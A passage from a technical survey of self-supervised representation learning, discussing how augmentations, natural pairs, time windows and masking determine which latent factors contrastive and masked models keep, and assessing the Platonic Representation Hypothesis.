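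This is compatible with the block-identifiability theorem, in which every minimizer recovers all the content, because the two results allow different encoders. The suppression result allows any measurable function, including ones with jumps. For example, if hue is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an encoder can put its odd-numbered decimal digits into one output and its even-numbered digits into another. The two outputs fill a square evenly, as two independent uniform factors would, but they contain only hue. The theorem rules this out by requiring a smooth encoder with exactly as many outputs as content factors. Real networks are continuous, but they can approximate such functions, and the training objective does not favor an encoder that uses every factor over another that does equally well.

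Suppression may also affect models that match pictures with text. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) relates it to the observation that CLIP, a model trained on photographs and their captions, can give very similar representations to images with clearly different meanings. Captions often leave out the details that distinguish such images, so the similarity could also arise because the image and caption don't share those details.

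### Methods that keep style on purpose

One way to stop an encoder from relying on an easy feature is to choose negative examples that match the positive pair on that feature. If every candidate is the same colour, for example, colour can't identify the positive match. Xiao and colleagues use this idea to keep information that augmentations would normally remove.

Leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC) gives one backbone several projection heads, each with its own embedding space. When the augmentations are rotation and colour changes, there are three spaces. In the general space, positive pairs differ in both rotation and colour, as in standard contrastive learning. In the rotation space, positive pairs have the same rotation but different colours, and the negatives include copies of the same photograph at other rotations. Those copies show the same object, so the encoder has to use rotation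 to distinguish them from the positives. The colour space works the same way, with rotation and colour swapped.

LooC shares augmentation settings between views, as Eastwood and colleagues do, but it also uses extra negatives. These may explain why it succeeded where rotating both members of a MoCo pair by the same angle did not. LooC reached 65.2% accuracy on the rotation test, compared with 61.1% for MoCo without rotation and 45.5% for MoCo with same-angle pairs. Its accuracy on object classes was 80.2%, slightly below the 81.0% of MoCo without rotation.

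The benefits were larger on tasks that need fine detail. With both colour and rotation spaces, accuracy at identifying 1,010 species rose from MoCo's 36.2% to 44.0%, and accuracy on 200 kinds of bird rose from 36.7% to 39.6%. Accuracy on the original 100 classes fell to 79.2%, but combining the features from all the heads brought it back to 81.2% and raised species accuracy to 46.1%.

Giving factors separate spaces can still reduce accuracy on some images. Adding a rotation space raised accuracy on photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds from 29.2% to 34.2%, but lowered it on corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones, from 48.2% to 42.7%. The designer therefore still has to choose which factors get their own space.

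Xu and Triesch's method, CIPER, adds a second head that predicts the augmentation's settings from the difference between two representations. On the rendered objects, this raised the $R^2$ for viewpoint from 0.13 to 0.87, and object recognition accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.9%. Each object's representations still formed a cluster, but within it they were now arranged by viewpoint. Keeping a style factor therefore doesn't have to make recognition worse.

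### What two trained models have in common

In Causal3DIdent, the encoder trained on small crops kept only background hue, which the encoder trained on colour distortion discarded, so their final outputs had almost nothing in common. In theory, the two should share whatever stays fixed in both kinds of training pairs, including the object's class, but suppression can remove some of this common content. Results with Barlow Twins suggest that even two models trained on the same pairs can differ if they learn different shortcuts.

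The layer before the projection can retain information that an augmentation should have removed. At this layer, a linear classifier identified the class 71% of the time after training on colour distortion and 43% after training on large crops. The layer also held information about the object's position in both cases, with average scores of 0.70 and 0.36 respectively, although crops should have removed it. The content common to a pair of views is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what two backbones share. The choice of pairs still made a clear difference to background hue, which scored 0.01 after colour distortion and 1.00 after large crops.

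The effect of surviving style on representational similarity depends on the test pictures. Suppose each object's views form a tight cluster, and viewpoint determines where a view lies within it. If the test set has one picture of each object, viewpoint will have little effect on which pictures are nearest neighbours. With hundreds of views of each object, most of a picture's nearest neighbours will be other views of the same object, and viewpoint could determine which ones.

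Two backbones may be similar partly because neither has discarded much of its input, which can be true even of untrained networks. Similarity beyond the common content is therefore weak evidence that models converge on a representation determined by the world, unless it exceeds the similarity between untrained networks of the same design. Low similarity at the final outputs is equally ambiguous, because the models may have learned different parts of the content that their pairs share.

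## Why might contrastive models converge on a representation given by the world?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis attributes the similarity between models to the world that produces their data. A photograph and its caption come from the same underlying reality, so a model that captures the statistics of either one well enough should end up modelling that reality. Phillip Isola, who co-wrote the paper, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* that vision and language models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by their shadows. Capable networks could also resemble one another because they had all learned the same quirks of their training data, but Huh and colleagues make the stronger claim that the networks share a statistical model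 of the world.

### Three pressures towards convergence

The first pressure toward convergence comes from having many tasks. Fewer representations work for ten tasks than for one, so models that can do more have fewer ways to differ. Huh and colleagues also treat training examples as constraints, and point out that some common objectives already contain many tasks. For example, a network that fills in randomly masked patches of a picture solves a different problem for each mask.

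A second possible reason is model capacity. If a training objective has a best representation, two large networks should both get close to it, while two small ones may settle on different approximations. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that when the objectives differ, this argument holds only if their best representations are similar.

The third reason is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend to find simple fits even when nothing in the loss rewards simplicity. Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger networks, which would lead them to the same simple solution.

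Capacity and a bias toward simple solutions can make models converge when they are trained on the same problem, but different pairing schemes can create different problems. For an encoder trained on small crops of Causal3DIdent images, for example, the simple solution was to use the background hue. The need to solve many tasks is therefore the most promising reason to expect models trained on different pairs to converge.

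### The formal argument

Huh and colleagues also work out which representation contrastive models would converge on in an idealized world. This world is a sequence of discrete events $z_1, z_2, \dots$ from an unknown distribution $\mathbb{P}(Z)$. An event can be the state of the world at one moment, or an index that links different observations of the same thing.

The next premise is that observations are deterministic and bijective. Each event gives exactly one photograph, and each photograph comes from exactly one event. The same holds for text and every other modality.

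Positive pairs are observations of events that are close in time. For a window of length $T$, the probability that $x_a$ and $x_b$ co-occur is

$$P_{\text{coor}}(x_a, x_b) \propto \sum_{|t-t'| \le T} \mathbb{P}(X_t = x_a,\; X_{t'} = x_b).$$

The learner sees two observations and has to judge whether they are a positive pair or two independent draws. If a fraction $q$ of its examples are positive pairs, the correct log odds are

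$$\log \frac{q\,P_{\text{coor}}(x_a,x_b)}{(1-q)\,P(x_a)P(x_b)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{P_{\text{coor}}(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)}}_{K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a,x_b)} + \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of the positive-pair kernel. The second is a constant. A learner that uses the inner products of its representations $g(x)$ as its log odds therefore does best when

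$$g(x_a)\cdot g(x_b) = K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a,x_b) + \text{constant}.$$

InfoNCE gives the same result, up to a change of scale that depends on the temperature.

Finally, a bijection only relabels events, so it preserves their probabilities. Two photographs co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two matching texts $y_a$ and $y_b$:

$$K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a,x_b) = K_{\text{PMI}}(z_a,z_b) = K_{\text{PMI}}(y_a,y_b).$$

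An image model and a text model therefore learn the same kernel, up to a constant, even if neither is trained on the other's data.

Inner products can't reproduce every possible table of numbers, but Huh and colleagues prove that they can reproduce the PMI if each event co-occurs with itself often enough and the values for pairs of different events are close together. They call this condition somewhat strict, but doubt that convergence requires inner products to match the PMI exactly.

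### A world with three events

Suppose the world is a traffic light that is green for two seconds, yellow for one and red for three, then repeats. The colour in each second is an event. A camera records each event as one of three photographs, and a writer records it as one of three words.

With a window of one second, we pick a random second and pair it with itself, the second before or the second after. Green and yellow co-occur with probability 1/18. Green has probability 1/3 and yellow 1/6, so by chance they would also co-occur with probability 1/18, and their PMI is log 1 = 0. Green and red co-occur just as often, but red is three times as common as yellow, so their PMI is log(1/3), or about −1.10. With rows and columns in the order green, yellow, red, the whole kernel is

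$$K_{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.69 & 0 & -1.10\\ 0 & 0.69 & -0.41\\ -1.10 & -0.41 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding 0.3 to every entry gives a table that inner products can reproduce. The squared distance between two events is $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$, so the added constant cancels. This distance is 1.39 between green and yellow, 1.95 between yellow and red, and 3.33 between green and red. The photographs and the words both end up in this arrangement, with yellow closer to green than to red.

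### Different datasets and different losses

The result can survive some differences in training data. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, study image-caption models like CLIP. They suppose that every training set is a filtered version of one underlying distribution $p^\star$:

$$p^{(a)}(x,y) \propto u_a(x)\,v_a(y)\,p^\star(x,y).$$

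The weights $u_a$ and $v_a$ might favour sharp photographs or English captions. If the chance of keeping a caption doesn't depend on its image, and vice versa, the best possible scores for any two such datasets differ only by a constant. A filter for English would break this condition if photographs of some places usually had captions in another language. Under the theorem, the datasets can differ in which images and captions are common, but the same process must pair images with captions in each.

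Changing the loss can alter the geometry even when the pairs stay the same. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, compare InfoNCE with the spectral contrastive loss in a finite version of the idealized world. With enough data, if InfoNCE places two events at squared distance $D$, the spectral loss places them at squared distance $2(1 - e^{-D/2t})$, where $t$ is a temperature. This preserves the order of the distances, so nearest neighbours agree, but compresses the large ones.

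### Evidence from colours and captions

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real data by comparing colours in pictures and in text. For pictures, they took 300,000 random samples of pixel colours within four pixels of one another in CIFAR-10 photographs and calculated the PMI of each pair of colours. For text, they put 20 colour words into short sentences such as "This color is red" and measured the distances between the sentences' representations in two language models. They then arranged the colours in three dimensions to match each set of distances, and rotated and scaled the results to fit CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly follow perceived differences. All the arrangements looked roughly the same.

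These arrangements came from very different pairings. The image-based arrangement used neighbouring pixels, one language model learned to fill in masked words, and the other, SimCSE, learned to match two noisy encodings of the same sentence. Agreement across such different training is evidence that some structure comes from the world, although the comparison covers only one factor and a small set of colours.

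The study supports the PMI formula itself less directly, because the researchers calculated PMI only for the pictures. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021), which inspired the text half of the study, found that larger language models match CIELAB better than smaller ones, but also that BERT, a large pretrained model, matches it markedly better than models built from PMI statistics. For text, then, similarity to human colour perception seems to depend on more than those co-occurrence counts. Networks still differ in how well they capture colour. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP came closest to people's fine-grained judgements of colour similarity.

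Huh and colleagues' other test concerns the premise that observations are bijective. They took photographs with very detailed captions, had a language model summarize each caption at several lengths, and measured representational similarity between vision models given the photographs and language models given the captions. Longer captions gave higher similarity, as we would expect if a fuller description comes closer to identifying a single scene. However, *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) points out that length is only a proxy for information.

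Later work found that combining observations has a similar effect. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), averaging the representations of several captions of one image made them easier to predict from the image, though the benefit levelled off at about ten captions. Averaging several generated images of one caption helped in the other direction, up to about seven images. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) reports that using several captions per video also raises similarity. An image can have many captions and a caption can describe many images, so neither modality is a bijective observation of the scene.

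These tests all vary the inputs given to trained models, not the pairs the models learned from. They show that models look more alike when their inputs share more information. We would expect this whether the common structure comes from the world or from the pairing scheme. The computer scientist Alexei Efros objects in Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and their captions in Huh and colleagues' main comparison contain very similar information by design, while much of what we encounter is hard to translate between modalities.

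### Where the pairing scheme enters

The window $T$ is part of the definition of co-occurrence, so the kernel depends on it. If we widen the traffic light's window from one second to two, the kernel becomes

$$K_{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.18 & -0.22\\ 0.18 & 0.18 & -0.22\\ -0.22 & -0.22 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows for green and yellow are now identical, so the best model gives them the same representation. Suppose an image model used the one-second window and a text model used the two-second window. Both could reach their optimum, yet only the image model would distinguish green from yellow. More data or a larger network wouldn't remove this difference, and neither would adding a constant or changing the scale.

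Word embeddings show a similar effect. Skip-gram learns to tell pairs of words that occur near each other from random pairs, and its window sets how many words apart they can be. According to *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015), large windows tend to group words by topic, such as "dog", "bark" and "leash", while small ones tend to group words with similar grammatical functions. Ri and Tsuruoka (2020), in *Revisiting the Context Window for Cross-lingual Word Embeddings*, trained skip-gram on Wikipedia text with different windows. The nearest neighbours of "typological" included "mechanistic" and "architectonic" with a window of one word, and "typology" and "dialectology" with a window of ten.

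Ri and Tsuruoka also translated words by fitting rotations between English embeddings and embeddings in four other languages. When the English context window was wider, the best window for the other language was wider too. Translation also improved when both windows grew, probably because topics vary less between languages than grammar does. The languages may therefore share a structure that comes from the world, but the window size affects how much of it the embeddings capture.

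Huh and colleagues also apply their result to SimCLR, which has no time window. The PMI formula still holds, but $P_{\text{coor}}$ is now how often the augmentation program produces two pictures from the same photograph. For a red cube and a blue cube in the same place, the PMI can be high for model A, but it is minus infinity for model B, whose crops never pair them. Both models train on the same pictures, so a lossy change of modality can't explain the difference. The last step of the argument fails because it requires every model to draw its pairs from the same events in the same way. Balestriero and LeCun make shared pairs an explicit premise of their theorem and call the hypothesis "a statement about positive views".

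Even the colour study has a window, since it counts colours as co-occurring only when they appear within four pixels of each other. Pixels that close together often lie on the same surface, so similar colours co-occur. If the radius were as wide as the picture, grass green and sky blue would co-occur much more often, and the resulting arrangement of colours might look less like human perception.

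### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Huh and colleagues say that their mathematical argument strictly holds only for bijective observations. On their project page, they note that the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green, and a picture can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech. For observations that lose information or vary at random, they suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which the information that two inputs share limits how similar their representations can become. Under this hypothesis, large enough models would still converge if their inputs were sufficiently rich.

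They also expect less convergence between special-purpose systems. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do best with shortcuts that don't model the wider world. Some of the observed convergence may also come from researchers' habits, since they often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware. A standard set of image augmentations could make models alike in the same way, because engineers copied one another's pairs.

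Even perfect convergence wouldn't settle what the models represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish the modest claim that models share a statistical model of their observations from the stronger claim that they recover the structure of reality. They argue that similarity between representations can't establish the stronger claim, because it doesn't determine what any internal state stands for. The formal argument for convergence supports only the modest claim, since its conclusion is about how often pairs of events occur together.

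### Can many tasks outweigh one pairing scheme?

The best defense of the hypothesis is that capable models don't depend on a single pairing scheme. They have to perform many tasks, and each can require information that another ignores. A model that must report an object's shape, hue, position and lighting has to keep all four, whatever augmentations it also trained on.

This reply works for tasks that require the encoder to keep information. Adding augmentations to one contrastive loss can have the opposite effect, because it gives the encoder more factors to discard. Huh and colleagues note that contrastive learning produces distances that suit many classification tasks at once. But if those tasks give both members of every positive pair the same label, none of them requires the factors that vary within pairs. The reply applies better to methods such as LooC, which use separate objectives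 to preserve different factors.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested how the number of training tasks affects representations in a small artificial world made up of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Transformers learned to answer geometric questions about the cities, such as the distance between two of them or the area of a triangle, from city codes and answers without seeing the coordinates. Models trained on different single tasks arranged the cities very differently, even though they reached high accuracy. Models trained on two or three tasks had much more similar representations, with CKA scores of about 0.85 in the later layers, even when they had no task in common.

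This is good evidence that training on several tasks can make models' representations converge without shared training objectives. However, every task depended on the same coordinates, and all the models had the same type of architecture. Park could also recover the coordinates with a linear readout from most of the single-task models, so the extra tasks mainly changed how the models arranged information they already had. Models A and B differ in which information they keep, and the experiment doesn't test whether more tasks would reduce that kind of difference.

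Theory supports the reply only in a narrower case. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that if two networks without redundant units have final layers that match up to a linear map, their individual units generally match in earlier layers too. They use this to argue that hard tasks leave little room for different solutions. But their argument covers two networks that solve the same task, whereas the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about networks that solve different tasks in the same world. They write that support for that hypothesis is still mostly empirical.

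## Do naturally occurring pairs remove the designer's choice?

Huh and colleagues' argument fails when engineers choose different augmentations. Naturally occurring pairs, which nobody makes by altering an observation, might avoid this problem. A camera records successive frames regardless of an engineer's aims, and people caption photographs for their own reasons. If such pairs hold the same factors fixed no matter who collects them, what a model learns could depend on its pairs and still be determined by the world rather than by an engineer's choices.

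| Natural pair | What usually stays the same | What changes, or appears on one side only |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring video frames | the objects, their colours, the lighting | positions, apparent sizes, camera angle |
| Photograph and caption | whatever the caption correctly mentions | unmentioned details, viewpoint, wording |
| Picture and sound of one event | the thing making the sound, what it is doing | colours, room acoustics |
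| Two photographs of one place | terrain, buildings | season, weather, light, passers-by |

Augmentation cannot produce some of these changes. In *Seasonal Contrast*, Mañas, Lacoste and colleagues (2021) give the example that no artificial alteration of a picture of a snowy summit shows what the summit looks like after the thaw.

### Two observations of a scene, or two corruptions of one observation

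Balestriero and LeCun explain the appeal of natural pairs by splitting each observation into the state of the scene and a nuisance, such as a photograph's viewpoint or a caption's wording. Two people's captions of one scene are worded separately, while two masked copies of one caption share its wording, and two crops of one photograph share its viewpoint. Balestriero and LeCun call two observations of one scene good views and two corruptions of one observation bad views. "Good" and "bad" refer only to agreement between modalities. A robot that steers by camera, for example, has to track its viewpoint, which no caption could supply.

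Their Theorem 3 puts a price on encoding nuisance. Take encoders $g_1$ and $g_2$ for two modalities, each with $k$ whitened outputs. Average an encoder's output over all the observations of each scene, and let $C$ be the covariance of these averages across scenes. If the output depends on the scene alone, $C$ is the identity matrix. If it depends on nuisance alone, $C$ is zero. The fraction of the representation that the scene explains is $\rho = \operatorname{tr}(C^{1/2})/k$, and for paired observations $x_1$ and $x_2$ of one scene,

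$$\min_Q \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Q\,g_1(x_1) - g_2(x_2)\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 2k\,\big(1 - \min(\rho_1, \rho_2)\big).$$

Unrelated representations are $2k$ apart on this measure. A photograph contains no information about how someone will word its caption, so a coordinate that tracks wording is uncorrelated with every output of an image encoder, whatever rotation is applied.

Balestriero and LeCun measured $\rho$ on Flickr photographs that have five captions each, using the 32 leading directions of each text encoder. For the encoder trained on pairs of captions of the same photograph, $\rho$ was 0.804, so by the theorem its squared distance from any image encoder is at least 12.6, out of a possible 64. For the encoder trained on masked copies of single captions, $\rho$ was 0.655 and the bound was 22.1. The squared distances from DINOv2, an image encoder trained on crops, were 33.5 and 39.4, respectively.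 Both are far above their bounds, so wording explains only part of the disagreement.

Proposition 3 assumes that corruptions disturb scene and nuisance independently. Let $\alpha_k$ be the correlation between the values that the $k$-th best preserved function of the scene takes on two corruptions of the same input, and let $\beta_1$ be the highest such correlation for any function of the nuisance. If the eigenvalues have a gap after the $k$-th, an encoder with $k$ outputs encodes nuisance exactly when $\beta_1 > \alpha_k$.

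For example, if the scene functions have correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and one feature of the wording has 0.7, the first output encodes the best-preserved scene function and the second encodes the wording feature. The third encodes their product, whose correlation of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 is still above 0.6. Two of the three outputs then depend on wording, and the squared distance from any whitened image encoder is at least 4 out of 6. With separately written captions, the correlation along wording is zero, so every scene function with a positive correlation comes before any function of the wording.

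Real corruptions don't separate scene from nuisance this cleanly. If we mask the first two words of "a dog runs on the beach" and "a child runs on the beach", the same words remain, so the pairs connect two scenes. Theorem 4 covers such cases using what Balestriero and LeCun call the induced world kernel, which measures how often a positive pair joins an observation of one scene to an observation of another. Each encoder learns the top eigenfunctions of its induced kernel, up to a rotation and an error $\tau$. The distance between two encoders therefore differs from the distance between their kernels' eigenfunctions by at most $\tau_1 + \tau_2$. The error grows as the pairs mix scene with nuisance. The theorem also requires the $k$-th eigenvalue to exceed both the next one and any correlation that the pairs keep along nuisance.

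When views are made by corruption, the kernel depends on the dataset as well as on the views. Light masking mostly pairs a caption with itself, so all the descriptions of one scene are connected only if the collection of captions is dense. Heavy masking connects different scenes, and more data doesn't remove those connections. With good views, $\tau$ is zero and the induced kernel relates the scenes themselves.

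But the theorem takes that relation between scenes as given. Pairing every scene only with itself would leave no eigenvalue gap, so some pairs have to join different states of the world, and the designer has to decide which states are close enough to pair. In video, the designer does this by choosing the time between frames.

### What captions hold fixed

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved block-identifiability for views that come from one renderer, which excludes pairs such as a photograph and a sentence. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) give each modality its own renderer, its own encoder and some latent factors that the other modality lacks. They prove that training the two encoders together still recovers the content as a block. They keep the other assumptions, including continuous factors and a known number of content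 factors.

Daunhawer and colleagues tested their theorem on images of rendered objects paired with generated descriptions. Each description gave the object's shape, rough position and colour, but the colour name came from one of three palettes picked at random, so the same hue could have different names. Rotation, background colour and the spotlight's position appeared only in the image. Encoders with at least three or four outputs kept shape and position well and mostly discarded the factors found only in the image. Larger encoders also kept some of the object's colour. Contrary to the theorem, a classifier could tell which of five phrasings a description used 48% to 80% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete.

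Caption writers leave out most of what a picture shows and sometimes describe it wrongly. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) model the omissions as selection bias and the errors as perturbation bias. If the caption for a large black cat reads "a cat that is red", the size is missing and the colour is wrong. They prove that at the optimum both encoders depend only on the factors that captions mention and never misstate. This applies even to the image encoder, although the photograph shows the cat's size and colour. More pairs of the same kind don't help, because the optimum already assumes unlimited data.

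The guarantee for the remaining factors is weaker than block-identifiability. Cai and colleagues show that the encoder gives nearby values of the content different representations, but it may give two distant values the same one.

In the simulations with independent factors, the representation predicted the mentioned factors with an $R^2$ near 1 and the omitted ones with an $R^2$ near 0. On Causal3DIdent, when the captions gave only the object's shape, only shape was predictable. When they also gave position, colour became partly predictable, because colour depends on position in that dataset.

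The theorem assumes that every caption omits the same factors. Real captions vary, so training probably weakens a factor such as colour more often than it erases it. Cai and colleagues counted how often words for 146 visual concepts appear in the captions of LAION-400M, a large web dataset. The average colour word appears in 2.16% of captions and the average object word in 1.63%, but terms for photographic post-processing appear in only 0.0118%. These rates don't show how often people omit something that is in the picture, since any given object is absent from most pictures. Two models trained on this dataset recognized animals and objects better than emotions or personality traits, as the theory would suggest, though emotions and traits are also harder to see.

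### How things change in natural video

Nobody writes a caption for a pair of video frames, so video may be the better case for world-given pairs. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, measured over 300,000 changes in the outlines of objects between frames. The footage came from YouTube videos and from a dataset for self-driving cars. In both, an object's position and size usually changed very little, with an occasional large jump. The researchers describe the change in a factor from one frame to the next by

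$$p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}) \propto \exp\big(-\lambda\,|z_t - z_{t-1}|^{\alpha}\big).$$

An $\alpha$ of 2 gives the normal distribution, and smaller values give sparser changes. The best fit was around 0.5.

Sparse changes separate the factors, which block-identifiability can't do. Smith had to design augmentation strengths to tell horizontal and vertical position from their sum and difference, but here the changes in the footage are enough. With sparse changes, most large steps run along one axis. Rotating the axes would make these steps diagonal, and diagonal steps are rare under the sparse distribution. Klindt and colleagues prove that a generative model with the right $\lambda$ and an $\alpha$ below 2 recovers every factor up to order and sign if the factors are independent.

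The independence assumption fails in the footage, where a moving object often changes position and apparent size together. The measurements also cover only outlines, so they don't include changes in hue or lighting. The time between frames also mattered. On outlines of pedestrians, the average correlation between learned coordinates and true factors rose from 66.1% with frames 0.05 seconds apart to 79.6% with frames 0.15 seconds apart, then levelled off at longer gaps.

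### A short window and a long one

Suppose cameras watch many tables. Each table holds one object, which slides back and forth so quickly that its position in one frame doesn't predict its position a second later. The only light is daylight, which is bright for 12 hours and dim for 12. One engineer pairs frames taken one second apart, and another pairs frames from the same cameras taken six hours apart. The table gives the correlation between paired frames for each factor at these two gaps, and at a third for comparison.

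| Latent factor | 1 second apart | 6 hours apart | 24 hours apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighting | 0.99995 | 0 | 1 |

Only one in 43,200 of the one-second pairs spans dawn or dusk, so lighting is effectively content, and the first engineer's model should keep shape, hue and lighting, like model B. Half of the six-hour pairs join a bright frame to a dim one, so the second engineer's model should keep shape and hue but lose lighting. Both engineers used unaltered footage of the same world, but as with the traffic light, more footage wouldn't remove the difference between their models.

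Satellite images pose this problem in practice. Mañas and colleagues collected images of about 200,000 places, five per place and roughly three months apart, and paired images of the same place. A model that ignores the seasons should be good at classifying land cover but bad at tracking deforestation. To handle both tasks, they adapted LooC's separate embedding spaces so that one ignores seasonal change and another keeps it. On land-cover classification with a linear readout, a model trained on ordinary augmentations reached a mean average precision of 70.8 out of 100. Adding seasonal pairs raised this to 73.6, and using separate spaces raised it to 77.0. Keeping seasonal information therefore didn't hurt even on a task that should favour ignoring it, although the separate spaces also came with harder negatives, which may explain part of the gain.

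Mall, Hariharan and Bala (2023) chose a different boundary between positives and negatives in *Change-Aware Sampling and Contrastive Learning for Satellite Images*. According to IRIP-BUAA's reading note of the same title, they treat images of one place taken within a few months of each other as positive pairs, and much later images of it as negatives. The encoder must then represent lasting changes, such as new buildings, but not seasonal ones. Mall and colleagues report relative improvements over the best earlier method of 8.5% in change detection and 6.5% in labelling the regions of an image.

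### Sensors, places and captions are choices too

The sensor limits what a pair can share. Huh and colleagues note that touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, so an encoder trained on pairs of touch and sight should lose colour. Yao and colleagues accordingly define content and style only relative to a chosen set of views. Even with a single satellite, the designer must choose which spectral bands to use, and Mañas and colleagues used three of the 12.

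They also chose the locations, sampling around the 10,000 most populous cities because most of the planet is ocean, forest or desert. They skipped images with more than 10% cloud, so training on these pairs does little to teach a model to ignore clouds.

Cai and colleagues suggest editing captions to control which attributes the encoder keeps, so a designer can use captions for the same purpose as colour distortion. Balestriero and LeCun say the main caveat to their results is where good views come from, because someone has to know which texts describe the same scene. In their largest dataset, two of the three texts for each image come from a captioning model that receives images through CLIP's image encoder, so those texts are unlikely to include anything CLIP discards.

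### Is a narrower choice enough?

A defender of naturally occurring pairs can reply that these choices leave the designer much less freedom than augmentation does. An engineer can write augmentations that turn every picture grey or upside down. Picking a time window only sets how long the world has to change between views, so it can't introduce changes that never happen naturally, such as one kind of object turning into another.

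The reply is stronger than it first looks, because if an engineer pairs all frames up to some maximum time apart, raising the maximum can move factors from content to style but never back. If two engineers choose different maximums, the content shared under the shorter one therefore includes all the content shared under the longer one, whereas the content of models A and B only partly overlaps. This doesn't hold when frames are paired at an exact gap. Lighting drops out of the content at six hours and returns at 24, and season would also return in satellite images taken a year apart.

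Designers may also agree without trying to. Klindt and colleagues found the same sparse pattern of change in YouTube clips and in footage from cars, although people filmed them for different purposes. This is decent evidence that some statistics of natural pairs come from the world, at least for position and size. Agreement between caption datasets is harder to interpret. People everywhere may mention objects more often than post-processing, and models trained on their captions would then share content because of what people find worth mentioning.

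The claim that the world supplies the pairs is most convincing for factors that both views would share under nearly any plausible choice of window, sensor or caption. An object's shape is a good candidate because it persists from frame to frame, can be felt as well as seen, and can often be inferred from the noun in a caption, whereas lighting and season are poor candidates.

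## Do masked and predictive methods have invariances of their own?

Masked and predictive methods split a single observation, such as a picture or a document, and train a network to predict one part from another. They don't need natural pairs or a long list of augmentations, but the designer still chooses how to split the observation, and that choice affects what the network learns.

### How the methods split an observation

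A masked autoencoder (MAE) cuts an image into square patches and hides most of them, typically 75%. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a decoder uses the encoder's output to predict the hidden pixels. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true pixels.

JEPAs predict representations instead of pixels. In I-JEPA, a version for still images, an encoder processes part of an image, and a predictor estimates the representations of the missing regions from the encoder's output and the regions' positions. A slowly updated copy of the encoder produces the target representations. Garrido, Assran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning* that predicting representations lets the network leave out details that are too hard to predict.

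A next-token language model reads the beginning of a text, called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

| Method | Input | Target | What the two usually share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | visible patches | pixels of the hidden patches | objects, colours, lighting |
| I-JEPA | context region | representations of the target regions | objects, colours, lighting |
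| Next-token prediction | prefix | next token | topic, facts, the author's style |

The visible and hidden halves of a red cube have the same hue and lighting, and the visible half usually reveals the cube's shape and position. Masking therefore treats all four latent factors in the running example as content. If a masked model recovered all four, we could compute the outputs of both models A and B from its representation.

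The two halves don't share details confined to a few pixels, such as a speck of dust. But training puts less pressure on an MAE to discard these details than it puts on a contrastive model to discard style. The contrastive alignment term rises if a representation includes details that the two views don't share, whereas the MAE's reconstruction error stays the same as long as the decoder ignores them.

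Both MAE and I-JEPA still randomly crop and resize their training images, but the visible and hidden parts come from the same crop. Cropping therefore adds variety to the data without training the model to ignore position.

### Pairs that masking creates implicitly

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022) argue in *How Mask Matters* that masking also creates positive pairs between different pictures. Suppose a red car and a blue car have identical wheels in the same place, and the mask hides those wheels. The network has to produce the same pixels from two different visible parts, which pushes it to represent them similarly. If the mask hides the bodywork instead, the targets differ, so the network has to represent the colour.

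Let $M(x_1 \mid x_2)$ be the probability of visible part $x_1$ given hidden part $x_2$. Two visible parts form an implicit pair with probability

$$A(x_1, x_1^+) = \mathbb{E}_{x_2}\big[M(x_1 \mid x_2)\,M(x_1^+ \mid x_2)\big].$$

Let $h(x_1)$ be the reconstruction from $x_1$, scaled to length one. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_1)\cdot h(x_1^+)\big] - \varepsilon + \text{constant},$$

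where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed for an ordinary autoencoder that uses the same decoder without masking. A low reconstruction error therefore requires implicit partners to have similar reconstructions. The result extends to the encoder's own output if the decoder can't stretch or shrink distances by more than a fixed factor.

In the theorem, two visible parts are partners only if their hidden parts are identical, which almost never happens with two different photographs. If every hidden part were unique, each visible part would be paired only with itself, and the theorem wouldn't connect different pictures. The explanation therefore depends on the network treating similar hidden parts alike, which the theorem doesn't prove.

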